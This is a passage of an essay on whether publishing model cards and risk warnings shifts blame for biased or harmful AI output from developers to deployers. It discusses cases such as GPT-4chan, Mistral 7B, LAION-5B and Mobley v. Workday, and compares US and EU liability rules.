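The developer may also deal with the problem more cheaply than employers can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 employers use the model, and that a proper test for hiring bias costs the developer $50,000 or each employer $5,000. If the employers all run their own tests, they spend $2.5 million, fifty times as much. Some will skip the test to save money. If the developer ran the test, employers would still need to do some testing, since a bias can change with the task and the instructions, but they would know what to look for.

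The applicant also didn't consent to the risk. A skier who passes an avalanche sign accepts a risk to himself, which is a good reason to blame the ski resort less if he gets hurt. The employer can't accept a risk for the applicant in the same way. The warning can help the applicant only if it leads the employer to protect him, so the developer's defence depends on whether it could reasonably expect the employer to do so.

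"May reflect social biases" gives little reason to expect it, because a warning that vague doesn't tell the employer what to test for.

Before the brief appeared, Welbl and colleagues had found that an output filter, which a deployer can add, reduced toxic text more than removing most of the training documents did. The brief therefore goes too far when it claims that harms such as hate speech can only be addressed in the model itself, not by the companies that later use it. Its argument is more convincing for hiring, because a biased ranking contains no offensive words for a filter to catch.

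Another weakness is the brief's assumption that developers are rich and the companies downstream are not. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) notes that the brief doesn't discuss open-source AI separately. A university group might publish a model that a multinational bank then uses for hiring. The group still chose the data, but the bank could more easily pay for the tests. The brief accepts that deployers should be responsible for the setting in which they use a model, but objects to making them responsible for everything.

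### The next person in the chain

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought preventing it was somebody else's job.

One engineer had built translation demos from existing components and published them for others to use. He accepted that translations could be biased, but expected the next engineer to know this, and thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". He also didn't take full responsibility for the software he had built on, because it came from an open-source project. Much like the developer in the hiring example, he had made something for general use, knew roughly what could go wrong and left it to whoever used it next. Widder and Nafus write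 that he seemed to be stating a fact rather than making an excuse.

Responsibility does not always pass along the chain to the people closest to the users. Some of those people did see harms more clearly, and they could choose their customers. But the technical lead at a company selling virtual-reality services to defence firms was glad to have programme managers between him and the customers, because it meant he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

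Widder and Nafus think that part of the cause is modularity, which means dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. This saves a lot of effort, but it also encourages engineers to treat everything outside their own part as someone else's concern. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. In the hiring example, if a software firm adapted the model and sold it to the employer, one more company could point to the card.

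These interviews make it less reasonable for a developer to assume that the next person will deal with the problem, though they can't show how common such attitudes are, and an engineer can be wrong about who is responsible. Even a reader who is willing to deal with the problem may not be able to. A student building cancer-detection software told the researchers that he didn't know enough about X-ray machines to recognise the limits of his data. Widder and Nafus doubt that better documentation would have solved this. A personnel department that reads about "social biases" may also not know enough to recognise a model's limits.

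The interviews also weaken the claim that a developer of open software has no influence after release. One company offered its software both as an open download and as a download that required an email address. An employee preferred the second because the company knew who its users were and could write to them. The developer of the hiring model could likewise ask employers to register, then tell them if it discovered the dialect bias a month after release. It couldn't force anyone to act, but its lack of control comes partly from how it chose to release the model.

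### Sharing responsibility

A middle position is that disclosure gives the deployer new duties without cancelling the developer's. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The proposal concerns companies that use AI in regulated industries and leaves them with the primary responsibility. The table applies these four tests to the hiring example.

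| Test | Developer | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Chose the data and trained the model | Chose to rank people with it and set the cut-off |
| Knowledge | Knows the data, and that some bias is likely | Knows the jobs and the applicants |
| Control | Over the model until release | Over every hiring decision |
| Ability to prevent harm | Can test and improve the model once for everybody | Can test it on real applications, or not use it |

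An employer that has been warned about a likely bias has a clearer duty to check for it. But the warning doesn't change the fact that the developer chose the data and could have tested the model.

Two parties can both be to blame for one harm, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. If two lifeguards see a swimmer in trouble and each leaves the rescue to the other, neither can claim to be only half to blame. Likewise, the employer's carelessness can be a serious fault without reducing the developer's fault.

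The warning may still reduce the developer's blame because it is a precaution, even if it does not shift responsibility to the employer. A developer that takes a useful precaution has behaved better than one that takes none. How much better depends on how much protection the warning could be expected to give and what else the developer could have done.

An obvious objection is that if everybody shares responsibility, nobody has to answer for the harm. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain itself to another, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose a penalty. A model card provides some explanation, but the applicant can't question it, and publishing it doesn't oblige the developer to reply.

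Sharing responsibility would therefore have to include deciding who answers to whom. The applicant can most easily go to the employer, the only party he knows about. The employer can explain why it rejected him, but only the developer can answer for a pattern that affects speakers of his dialect at hundreds of companies. Cooper and colleagues leave open whether the developer would owe an explanation to everyone in the group, because all of them faced a higher risk, or only to those the model harmed.

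### Specific warnings, cheap repairs and careless employers

The case for blaming the employer is much stronger if it uses the model despite a specific warning. Suppose the card shows that, in a test, the model ranked applications in the man's dialect an average of four places lower than the same applications in standard English. The employer then knows who is likely to lose out and by how much. Anyone who thinks the developer is still equally to blame has to say what else it should have done. If it could not have repaired the model at a reasonable cost, the only remaining answer is that it should not have released the model, which would also have kept it from people who use it for harmless tasks.

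But precise figures can also become an excuse. Cooper and colleagues describe an imaginary system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. When it misses one, its engineers can reply that it is working exactly as expected, which treats the error rate as unavoidable when it is partly the result of their own decisions. The developer of the hiring model could similarly point out that the applicant lost four places, as predicted in the card, but the card's accuracy does not show that the ranking was acceptable.

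Now suppose the developer had used a crude word list that deleted most of the training text in the man's dialect, and an engineer could have corrected the list in a few days before training. It is hard to accept that it was enough to spend an hour describing the fault instead, as a defender of disclosure would have to say. A garage that notices a loose brake cable and returns the car with only a note about it isn't excused when the car hits a pedestrian, even if the driver read the note.

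Often, though, the repair is expensive and might not work. Strict filters can remove the writing of the people they are meant to protect, and adding more text in a dialect might not change how the model judges people who speak it. In such cases, anyone who blames the developer for not fixing the model needs to name a remedy that would probably have worked. A specific warning may be the best the developer can offer until someone finds such a remedy.

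Finally, suppose that the card was specific and the employer never opened it. The employer is clearly at fault, and someone who believes that disclosure moves responsibility to the employer can reasonably blame only the employer. One employer's carelessness is mostly that employer's fault, but a developer can foresee carelessness as well as bias. If it learns that 350 of the 500 employers have ignored the warning, it knows that the warning isn't protecting most applicants. It then has a reason to do something else, such as writing to the employers or correcting the next version.

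The employer might also do everything right. It could read a vague card, test for bias by race and sex, find none, and never think of dialect. Its share of the blame would then be small. The developer's share would depend on whether it had known about the dialect bias or should have looked for it.

### Does writing down a risk increase the blame?

People are usually more to blame for a harm if they knew about the risk. Somebody who notices a crack in a ladder and sells it anyway is reckless, which is worse than carelessly missing the crack. A developer that describes a risk in its model card proves that it knew about the risk before release, so disclosure could make it more blameworthy.

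Three developers release models with the same dialect bias. One measured the bias and published the result, one measured it and kept quiet, and one never looked. The developer that kept quiet behaved worst, since it knew as much as the honest one but withheld this from everyone else. The honest developer is to blame for releasing the model knowing about the bias. The objection is mistaken because the card makes that knowledge easier to prove without adding to the blame.

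Comparing a developer that disclosed a risk with one that never looked for it is harder. Since Hofmann and colleagues published their results on dialect bias in 2024, a large company that doesn't test for it has chosen not to know, so its ignorance is a poor excuse. Blaming honest developers more than ignorant ones would also give companies a reason to stop testing. OpenAI's card for its child-protection classifier shows that the classifier works much worse for Black children, and it would be perverse to think better of competitors that have published nothing.

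Disclosing a risk doesn't make a developer innocent. If the developer knew about a serious bias and could easily have removed it, its own model card is good evidence against it. A vague warning is weaker evidence of knowledge, because a developer can copy it from another card without testing anything. The specific disclosures that help deployers most therefore also expose the developer to the most blame, which may be one reason they are rare.

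### GPT-4chan

In 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. He used bots to post more than 30,000 of the model's messages on 4chan without telling users there. He then published the model, called GPT-4chan, on Hugging Face. According to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, he also released a model card, code for running the model and a website where anyone could try it.

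Hugging Face at first accepted the card as part of the justification for hosting the model. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" in *Decision to Post*, a discussion that KCramer, a critic of the bots, had started. But he said Hugging Face would keep the model if the card and Kilcher's video warned clearly about its problems and the tool for trying it on the website stayed off. He thought researchers could learn from the model, partly because it had beaten GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness.

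Critics replied that the warning didn't address the main danger. One pointed out that somebody who wanted to flood a forum with abuse would download the model and automate it, so turning off the website's tool would hardly matter. Another, a doctor and safety researcher, wanted people to apply for access and describe their research, as they do for some medical data. A third entered four harmless tweets and got extreme replies to three of them. Four attempts are a small test, but they suggest that a user could get extreme text without trying very hard.

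Kilcher asked his critics to name an actual harm from the download that would have been impossible with other free models. This is a fair challenge, since anyone with enough skill could have trained a similar model on the same posts. But making a harm much easier to cause can be wrong even if it was already possible.

Hugging Face then restricted access to the model, and soon afterwards blocked downloads completely. In a later discussion that Kilcher opened, *Conditions for availability*, the company said that the block was indefinite and that it had found no licence or access system that would ensure people used the model only for research. An employee added that Hugging Face should have asked Kilcher to delay the release when he contacted the company a few weeks before it. By then, people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and copies were available on the Internet Archive.

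The card doesn't lessen Kilcher's blame for the bots' posts, because he both developed and deployed the model, and the people who read the posts had no warning. As KCramer put it, "Someone is responsible for that content, and I think that someone is you." The card matters more for later downloads, where a malicious user would share the blame or carry most of it. But malicious users are the least likely to be stopped by a warning, and might even treat it as an advertisement.

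Developers can help researchers without giving the model to everyone. frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, a later imitation of GPT-4chan, is available only to researchers, institutions and safety teams whose identity the developer has verified. Verification doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but the developer decides whether to admit each user instead of relying on users to restrain themselves.

### Mistral's missing safeguards

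The French company Mistral AI released its first model, Mistral 7B, in 2023. A researcher soon posted examples of its harmful answers. According to the technology news site 404 Media, Mistral then added a statement to its release page that the instruction-following version "does not have any moderation mechanism". It also added a similar line on Hugging Face after the release.

A warning comes too late for people who have already downloaded a model. The statement was at least clearer than "may reflect social biases". A company building a chatbot could tell from it that a particular safeguard was missing and that it would have to add its own, but not which harmful answers to expect or how often.

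For its next models, Mistral presented the lack of safety training as a benefit. In documentation reproduced in *Mixtral8x7B* (2023), the company says it wants to "empower users to test and refine moderation" for their own purposes, and directs those who want safer models to a tutorial. This approach has some merit, because a novelist and a children's charity need different limits, and a model that refuses to repeat abuse is of little use for detecting it. A deployer that read the documentation and gave children the model without making it safer would deserve most of the blame.

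The same defence wouldn't work in the rejected applicant's case. A moderation tool detects things like threats and slurs, and the employer's list of names contains neither. The applicant also isn't one of the users Mistral wanted to empower.

Mistral later offered deployers a classifier that sorts text into nine categories of harm. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) describes such safeguards as "critical to protecting downstream deployments". They were presumably also important in 2023, when the company left deployers to find or build their own. It is much more reasonable to expect deployers to act on a warning when the developer also gives them a working tool.

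### LAION-5B

In *LAION-5B*, Beaumont (2022) announced the German non-profit LAION's dataset of 5.85 billion image links. He called it "uncurated", warned that some pictures could be disturbing, and recommended it for research but not for finished commercial products. He also argued that open datasets let outsiders find dangers that might go unnoticed in closed ones.

LAION had reason to expect that some people wouldn't follow this advice. The licence for the list placed "no particular restriction" on its use. Beaumont thanked Stability AI, a company that makes commercial models, for computing resources, so LAION can hardly claim that commercial use was a surprise. Stability's popular image generator, Stable Diffusion, used parts of the dataset.

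In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the linked pictures included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. The research-only advice could not prevent this harm, because a university that followed it would still have downloaded the images, and the children in them had not consented to any use, including research.

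The case also shows how knowledge can count against a developer. 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such images in their datasets. But LAION hadn't relied on a warning alone. It pointed out in its *Safety Review for LAION 5B* (2023) that it had filtered the links for illegal content before release, and it took the dataset down as soon as the findings became public.

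LAION's filters weren't good enough, and a better method existed. For the revised dataset, LAION (2024) compared its records with 16.2 million digital fingerprints, mostly of known abuse images, from two child-protection organisations, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, and concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough. Online platforms had long used such fingerprints. LAION might have had trouble getting access to them in 2022, but if it couldn't, it could have delayed the release.

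LAION's openness allowed Thiel to find the problem, as Beaumont had hoped, and that counts in its favour. In 2024, LAION wrote that it took "full accountability" for the accuracy of what it published, and urged everyone with the old dataset to switch to the new one. Anyone who had already trained a model on the old dataset would have to deal with that model separately.

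## Does disclosure reduce a developer's legal liability?

In American product law, a manufacturer generally can't use a warning in place of a reasonable safety feature. If a company could cheaply fit a guard to a saw, printing "keep fingers away from the blade" on the handle isn't enough. The best-known statement of this principle is in the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement is a summary of case law, not a statute, but courts often follow it.

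*Remove Child Before Washing*, an article about warnings on dangerous products, quotes comment *l* to section 2, which says that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". If a manufacturer can reasonably adopt a safer design, it must do so instead of giving a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. Adequate warnings are normally enough when there is no reasonable alternative.

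Suppose a court applied this rule to language models. If a developer's word list had deleted most of the training text in one dialect, and the developer could have corrected the list in a few days, describing the fault in a model card would offer little protection. A developer whose model produced abuse would have to explain the lack of an output filter, since filtering worked well in the experiments by Welbl and colleagues. Dialect prejudice would be harder to sue over. Kondapally and colleagues had only mixed success in training it out of a small model, so a developer could argue that no safer design was available, and a specific warning might then be enough.

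The previous Restatement was more favorable to companies. Under comment *j* to its section 402A, a seller could assume that people would read and follow a warning, and a product that was safe if they did was not defective. *Remove Child Before Washing* points out that the two comments conflict. FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes two cases in which courts cited the newer one, but state courts don't have to adopt it. Warnings failed in the experiments with biased writing assistants, which is a reason to prefer the newer comment.

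A card can also protect a developer from the claim that it gave too little warning. But the Restatement covers only "harm to persons or property", as Ausness (2014) notes in *Danger Is My Business*, and American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. A rejected job applicant has lost a chance to earn money, which is neither kind of harm. Comment *l* is a good statement of principle, but victims of bias will rarely be able to use it to get compensation.

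### Design before information in the AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies a similar principle to high-risk AI systems, which include systems for selecting job applicants. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then add suitable controls for the risks it can't eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Any remaining risk must be acceptable. A provider that skipped the design and control steps and only documented the risks would break the rule, even if the documentation was good.

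Comment *l* helps a court decide who pays after an injury, while Article 9 sets out what companies must do beforehand and doesn't itself provide compensation. Article 9 also covers risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, which comment *l* mostly doesn't cover. But it is aimed at providers of high-risk systems, such as a firm selling hiring software, and a developer doesn't automatically become one by publishing a general-purpose model.

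EU institutions agreed in May 2026 to delay parts of the Act, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the first duties for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2, 2027.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, sets rules for compensation. It covers products that companies place on the EU market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software as a product and an AI developer as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to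 expect or that the law requires.

Courts will consider a product's labelling and instructions when they decide whether it is defective. But according to the directive's introduction, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product". A model card that warns of every imaginable bias is that kind of list. A developer also can't use its terms of service to exclude its liability to an injured person.

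Another party's fault also doesn't reduce what the developer owes the injured person. If a company ignores a model's card and builds the model into a product, and both the company and the developer are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. A developer that pays may then try to recover some of the money from the other company. This resembles the moral view that a deployer's carelessness doesn't cancel the developer's fault, although here the developer may be liable without being at fault.

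Disclosure can even weaken a developer's defence. A developer avoids liability if it proves that the scientific knowledge of the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. It would struggle to argue this about a defect described in its own model card.

Withholding information also carries legal risk. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If a defect is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the claimant may only have to show that it was likely. The developer can contest these presumptions, and the court must protect the developer's trade secrets.

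### Why most bias falls outside the directive

The directive would be very useful to victims of biased models if it covered discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss, but the European Parliament and Council state that these should not by themselves lead to liability under its rules. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological damage), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

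The job applicant whom a model ranked fourteenth because of his dialect therefore has no claim under the directive, however badly the developer behaved. Someone offended by a racist answer has no claim either. A teenager who developed a diagnosed illness after months of abusive messages from a chatbot might have one.

Bias can still matter when it causes one of the covered harms. Suppose a hospital uses software with a language model to sort patients by urgency, and the model underrates the pain of people who write in a certain dialect. A patient who waits too long and suffers a permanent injury can claim for the injury and argue that the bias was the defect. The developer couldn't defend itself just by pointing to a line about bias in its model card.

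Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A university group that published a model for research would probably be exempt, but a company that built the model into a commercial product could be liable for its defects. Giving software away can also be a commercial activity, and a court may have to decide whether it is when a company publishes a model's weights to attract customers.

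EU countries have to write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). By June, Hungary had adopted its law and nine other countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, had published bills, according to Inside Privacy. That summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* listed five countries with no known public progress: Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain. People in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait to rely on the new rules.

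The EU might eventually add rules for other harms. Members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

### A bill that would trade immunity for a model card

California's AB 2013 and the EU's training-data summary require disclosure without promising developers anything in return. In June 2025, U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a bill that would reward disclosure, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act. Its safe harbour would make developers who published a model card and some other documents immune from civil lawsuits over "errors" their products made in professional use.

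Before deployment, a developer would have to publish:

- a model card covering training data sources, test methods and results, intended uses, limitations and steps taken against risks;
- a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions given to the model, any guiding document used in training, and the instructions given to human raters;
- clear documentation for professionals about known limitations, the ways the product fails and the work it is suitable for.

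The developer could remove trade secrets unrelated to safety from the specification, but would have to justify each removal in writing. It would also have to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new kind of failure. It would lose the immunity for missing this deadline only if the delay caused harm.

Immunity wouldn't cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. State-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation could also go ahead, as could claims about use outside professional work.

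The specification would reveal much more than most developers publish now. For example, the instructions to raters might show whether they were told to look for prejudice against a dialect. The requirement for the card itself is weaker. The card must follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as the cards of the developer's peers, so if most companies publish little about bias, a developer might qualify by publishing equally little.

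The bill would give the developer no immunity in the hiring example, where an employer uses a model to rank applicants. The bill applies only when the user is a "learned professional", meaning someone with a licence and a duty of care to clients, such as a doctor or lawyer. A recruiter usually has no such licence, and a job applicant isn't the employer's client.

### Would a biased answer count as an error?

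The bill's definition of an error includes an output that is false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. A product also makes an error if it fails at a task that it expressly or implicitly represents itself as able to do. The bill doesn't mention bias. The invented cases below show how a court might apply the definition.

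| Output | Would it count as an error? |
|---|---|
| A model tells a doctor that Black patients feel less pain | Probably, since the claim is false and harm is foreseeable |
| A model summarising evidence for a lawyer leaves out important facts from a witness who uses a dialect | Probably, since the summary is incomplete |
| A model recommends a smaller settlement for a woman than for a man with the same injury | Unclear, since a recommendation may be unfair without being false |
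| A model puts a racist insult in a draft letter | Probably not, unless the developer had implied that the model wouldn't do this |

A narrow definition of "error" would help people who want to sue, because the immunity covers only errors. If an unfair recommendation isn't an error, ordinary law applies. A developer facing a lawsuit might therefore argue that its model had made an error, while the injured client argued that the model was biased but had not made an error.

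### The case for the bill and the case against it

The bill's opening section gives its supporters' main reasons. Uncertainty about liability discourages professionals from using a helpful technology, and secrecy makes it hard for them to judge when a product is suitable. Professionals also have a duty to understand their tools, which requires good information. A doctor who knows how a model fails can check its answers in ways most users can't, and can decide not to use it for certain patients.

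Disclosure suits this setting better than most because the reader has training, a legal duty to the person at risk and the power to reject the model's advice. The incentive might also persuade companies to publish documents they would otherwise keep private, although any company could still withhold them and accept ordinary liability.

But the patient hasn't agreed to it. Suppose a careful doctor reads the card, follows the instructions and still gives the wrong treatment because of a bias in the model. The patient might lose a case against the doctor, who wasn't negligent, and be unable to sue the developer, which is immune, leaving her to bear the whole cost.

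Immunity could also discourage repairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fixing a bias would cost a developer $1 million, and leaving it would cost $3 million in damages. Under ordinary liability, the developer saves $2 million by fixing the bias. With the safe harbour, it could publish a card for $50,000 and leave the bias alone, and patients would still be harmed. This is nearly the opposite of comment *l*, which counts the possibility of a reasonable repair against a developer that only gives a warning.

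The exception for recklessness would limit this, since a developer's model card could be evidence that it was reckless. But recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, and a developer that tested too little to discover the bias might be careless without being reckless. The bill would be fairer if a developer also had to show that it had tested for important biases and made reasonable repairs.

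The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee on the day Lummis introduced it. The bill was supposed to take effect on December 1, 2025, but it had not become law by then. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and someone would have to reintroduce it.

### How Colorado changed its mind

Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closer to treating documentation as evidence of good behaviour. It would have required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable discrimination. In a case brought by the attorney general, the court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if the developer had met the act's other requirements. These consisted largely of documentation, including an account of how the developer had tested for discrimination and tried to reduce it. The attorney general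 could have overcome the presumption with evidence of carelessness.

Disclosure would therefore have helped a developer considerably without giving it immunity. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers systems that materially influence important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Goodwin attributes the change to worries about overregulation, and notes that the new law drops the duties to assess a system's impact and run a risk management programme. The new law will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

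Under the new law, a developer must tell deployers the system's intended uses, its known harmful uses, the categories of its training data, its known limitations and how to use and monitor it. It doesn't have to tell the public. The rules also don't require the developer to test for bias, so if it never checks how its system treats a dialect, it may have no known problems with that dialect to disclose.

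Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. People who suffer discrimination can still sue under the state's existing laws, and under the statute, complying with the disclosure rules is no defence to such a claim.

### Relative fault and intended uses

If a system contributes to unlawful discrimination in Colorado, a court must divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to their share of the fault. In a hypothetical case where a job applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the developer and the employer that deployed the system equally at fault, each would pay $50,000. If the employer had ignored a specific warning from the developer, the court might reduce the developer's share to, say, 20%, or $20,000. The law doesn't specify how much a warning should count.

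How fault is divided matters most if one company can't pay. If the employer went bankrupt in the second case, the applicant might get only $20,000, because the law doesn't add a new right to collect the full amount from either company. Under the EU directive, an injured person could collect the full amount from the developer if the directive covered the harm and both companies were liable.

Colorado also voids contract clauses that would make the employer pay for the developer's own discrimination. It makes an exception for uses that the developer didn't intend, document, market, configure or agree to, but only if the developer has met its documentation duties, so disclosure directly helps the developer here.

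The same test of intended use limits when a developer is liable to people who suffer discrimination. Under the new fault rules, the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to. A company that advertises its model for ranking job applicants can therefore be liable, while one that publishes a general model and rules out hiring in its card has a much better defence, even if it could easily predict that some employers would ignore the restriction.

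An acceptable use policy may help too. The law excludes certain chatbots if nobody markets, configures or intends them for important decisions and a policy forbids using their output for that purpose. This gives developers a reason to write one, but an employer that set up a chatbot to rank applicants would probably lose the exclusion even with such a policy.

The AI Now Institute objected to this kind of rule in its brief on the AI Act. The EU directive comes closer to the institute's view because it requires courts to consider reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse. Colorado's rule is fairer to a developer whose customers deceive it, but less fair to an applicant when the developer forbids a use on paper while knowing that hundreds of employers rely on it. The Colorado statute leaves liability under other laws in place, so the applicant might still be able to sue under one of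 those.

### Mobley v. Workday

Discrimination law may already apply to some developers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, and all of them rejected him, some within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, as Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*.

Mobley's lawyers had to explain how a software company could break laws written mainly for employers. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected their theory that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted in July 2024 that it might be an employer's "agent", which federal discrimination laws also cover. Judge Rita Lin found that Mobley had plausibly accused Workday of "participating in the decisionmaking process" by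 recommending some candidates and rejecting others. By contrast, she said, the maker of a spreadsheet wouldn't be an agent if an employer used it to filter out everyone over forty.

The judge dismissed the claims of deliberate discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. Telling employers about the bias would not by itself remove that disadvantage. A model card might help show that an employer had chosen to use a risky feature, but it could also help applicants prove that the feature was biased.

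Judge Lin let the age discrimination claim go forward as a preliminary nationwide group action in May 2025. In her latest ruling on the claims themselves, on June 22, 2026, she also allowed claims under California law, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She rejected Workday's argument that its liability as an agent should depend on whether its customers were liable, because under California law an agent can be directly liable for its own part in the hiring process. She dismissed a new race claim by another plaintiff, an Asian American woman, because the plaintiffs hadn't asked for permission to add it.

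Workday denies responsibility. In November 2026 it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday argues there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them. Employers choose whether to turn the features on, and Workday claims applicants reported the same results from the 112 employers that did as from nearly 500 that didn't. It has asked the judge to break up the age group and refuse to let applicants bring their other claims as a class. The hearing on both requests is on March 9, 2027.

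Nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminated against Mobley or anyone else. The judge has decided only that some of the claims can go forward. One trial court's early rulings don't establish a general rule for companies that sell hiring software, let alone for developers of language models.

Chang suggests that if recruiters nearly always follow a system's recommendations, its seller should count as the employer's agent, even though a human formally makes the decision. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues, in which people largely followed a biased AI, gives this some support. But Chang argues that a developer who merely publishes a model's weights is not an agent of an employer who downloads them, because the employer hasn't handed any task to the developer. On that view, the developer in the hiring example would escape this kind of claim whether or not it had published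 a model card.

Chang contrasts Workday with OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in Georgia in 2025. ChatGPT had given a journalist false information about Walters, and the journalist realised within about an hour and a half that it was false. The court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. A warning is particularly relevant to defamation because it can stop a reader from believing a false statement, but it doesn't help an applicant who has already lost an interview because of a biased ranking.

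### The rules compared

| Rule | Does disclosure help the developer? | For which harms? |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement (Third), comment *l* | Yes, if no safer design was reasonable | Injury and property damage |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | It is required, but can't replace design and controls | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including discrimination |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Very little, and it can weaken one defence | Injury, including diagnosed psychological harm; damage to property and private data |
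| RISE Act (a bill) | Yes, with immunity unless the developer was reckless or worse | Errors in professional services to clients |
| Colorado's 2024 act (never took effect) | Yes, as part of a presumption of reasonable care | Discrimination in important decisions |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Partly, by limiting intended uses and perhaps reducing the developer's share of fault | Discrimination in important decisions |
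| *Mobley v. Workday* (undecided) | Untested, since the agent theory depends on who takes part in the decision | Discrimination in hiring |
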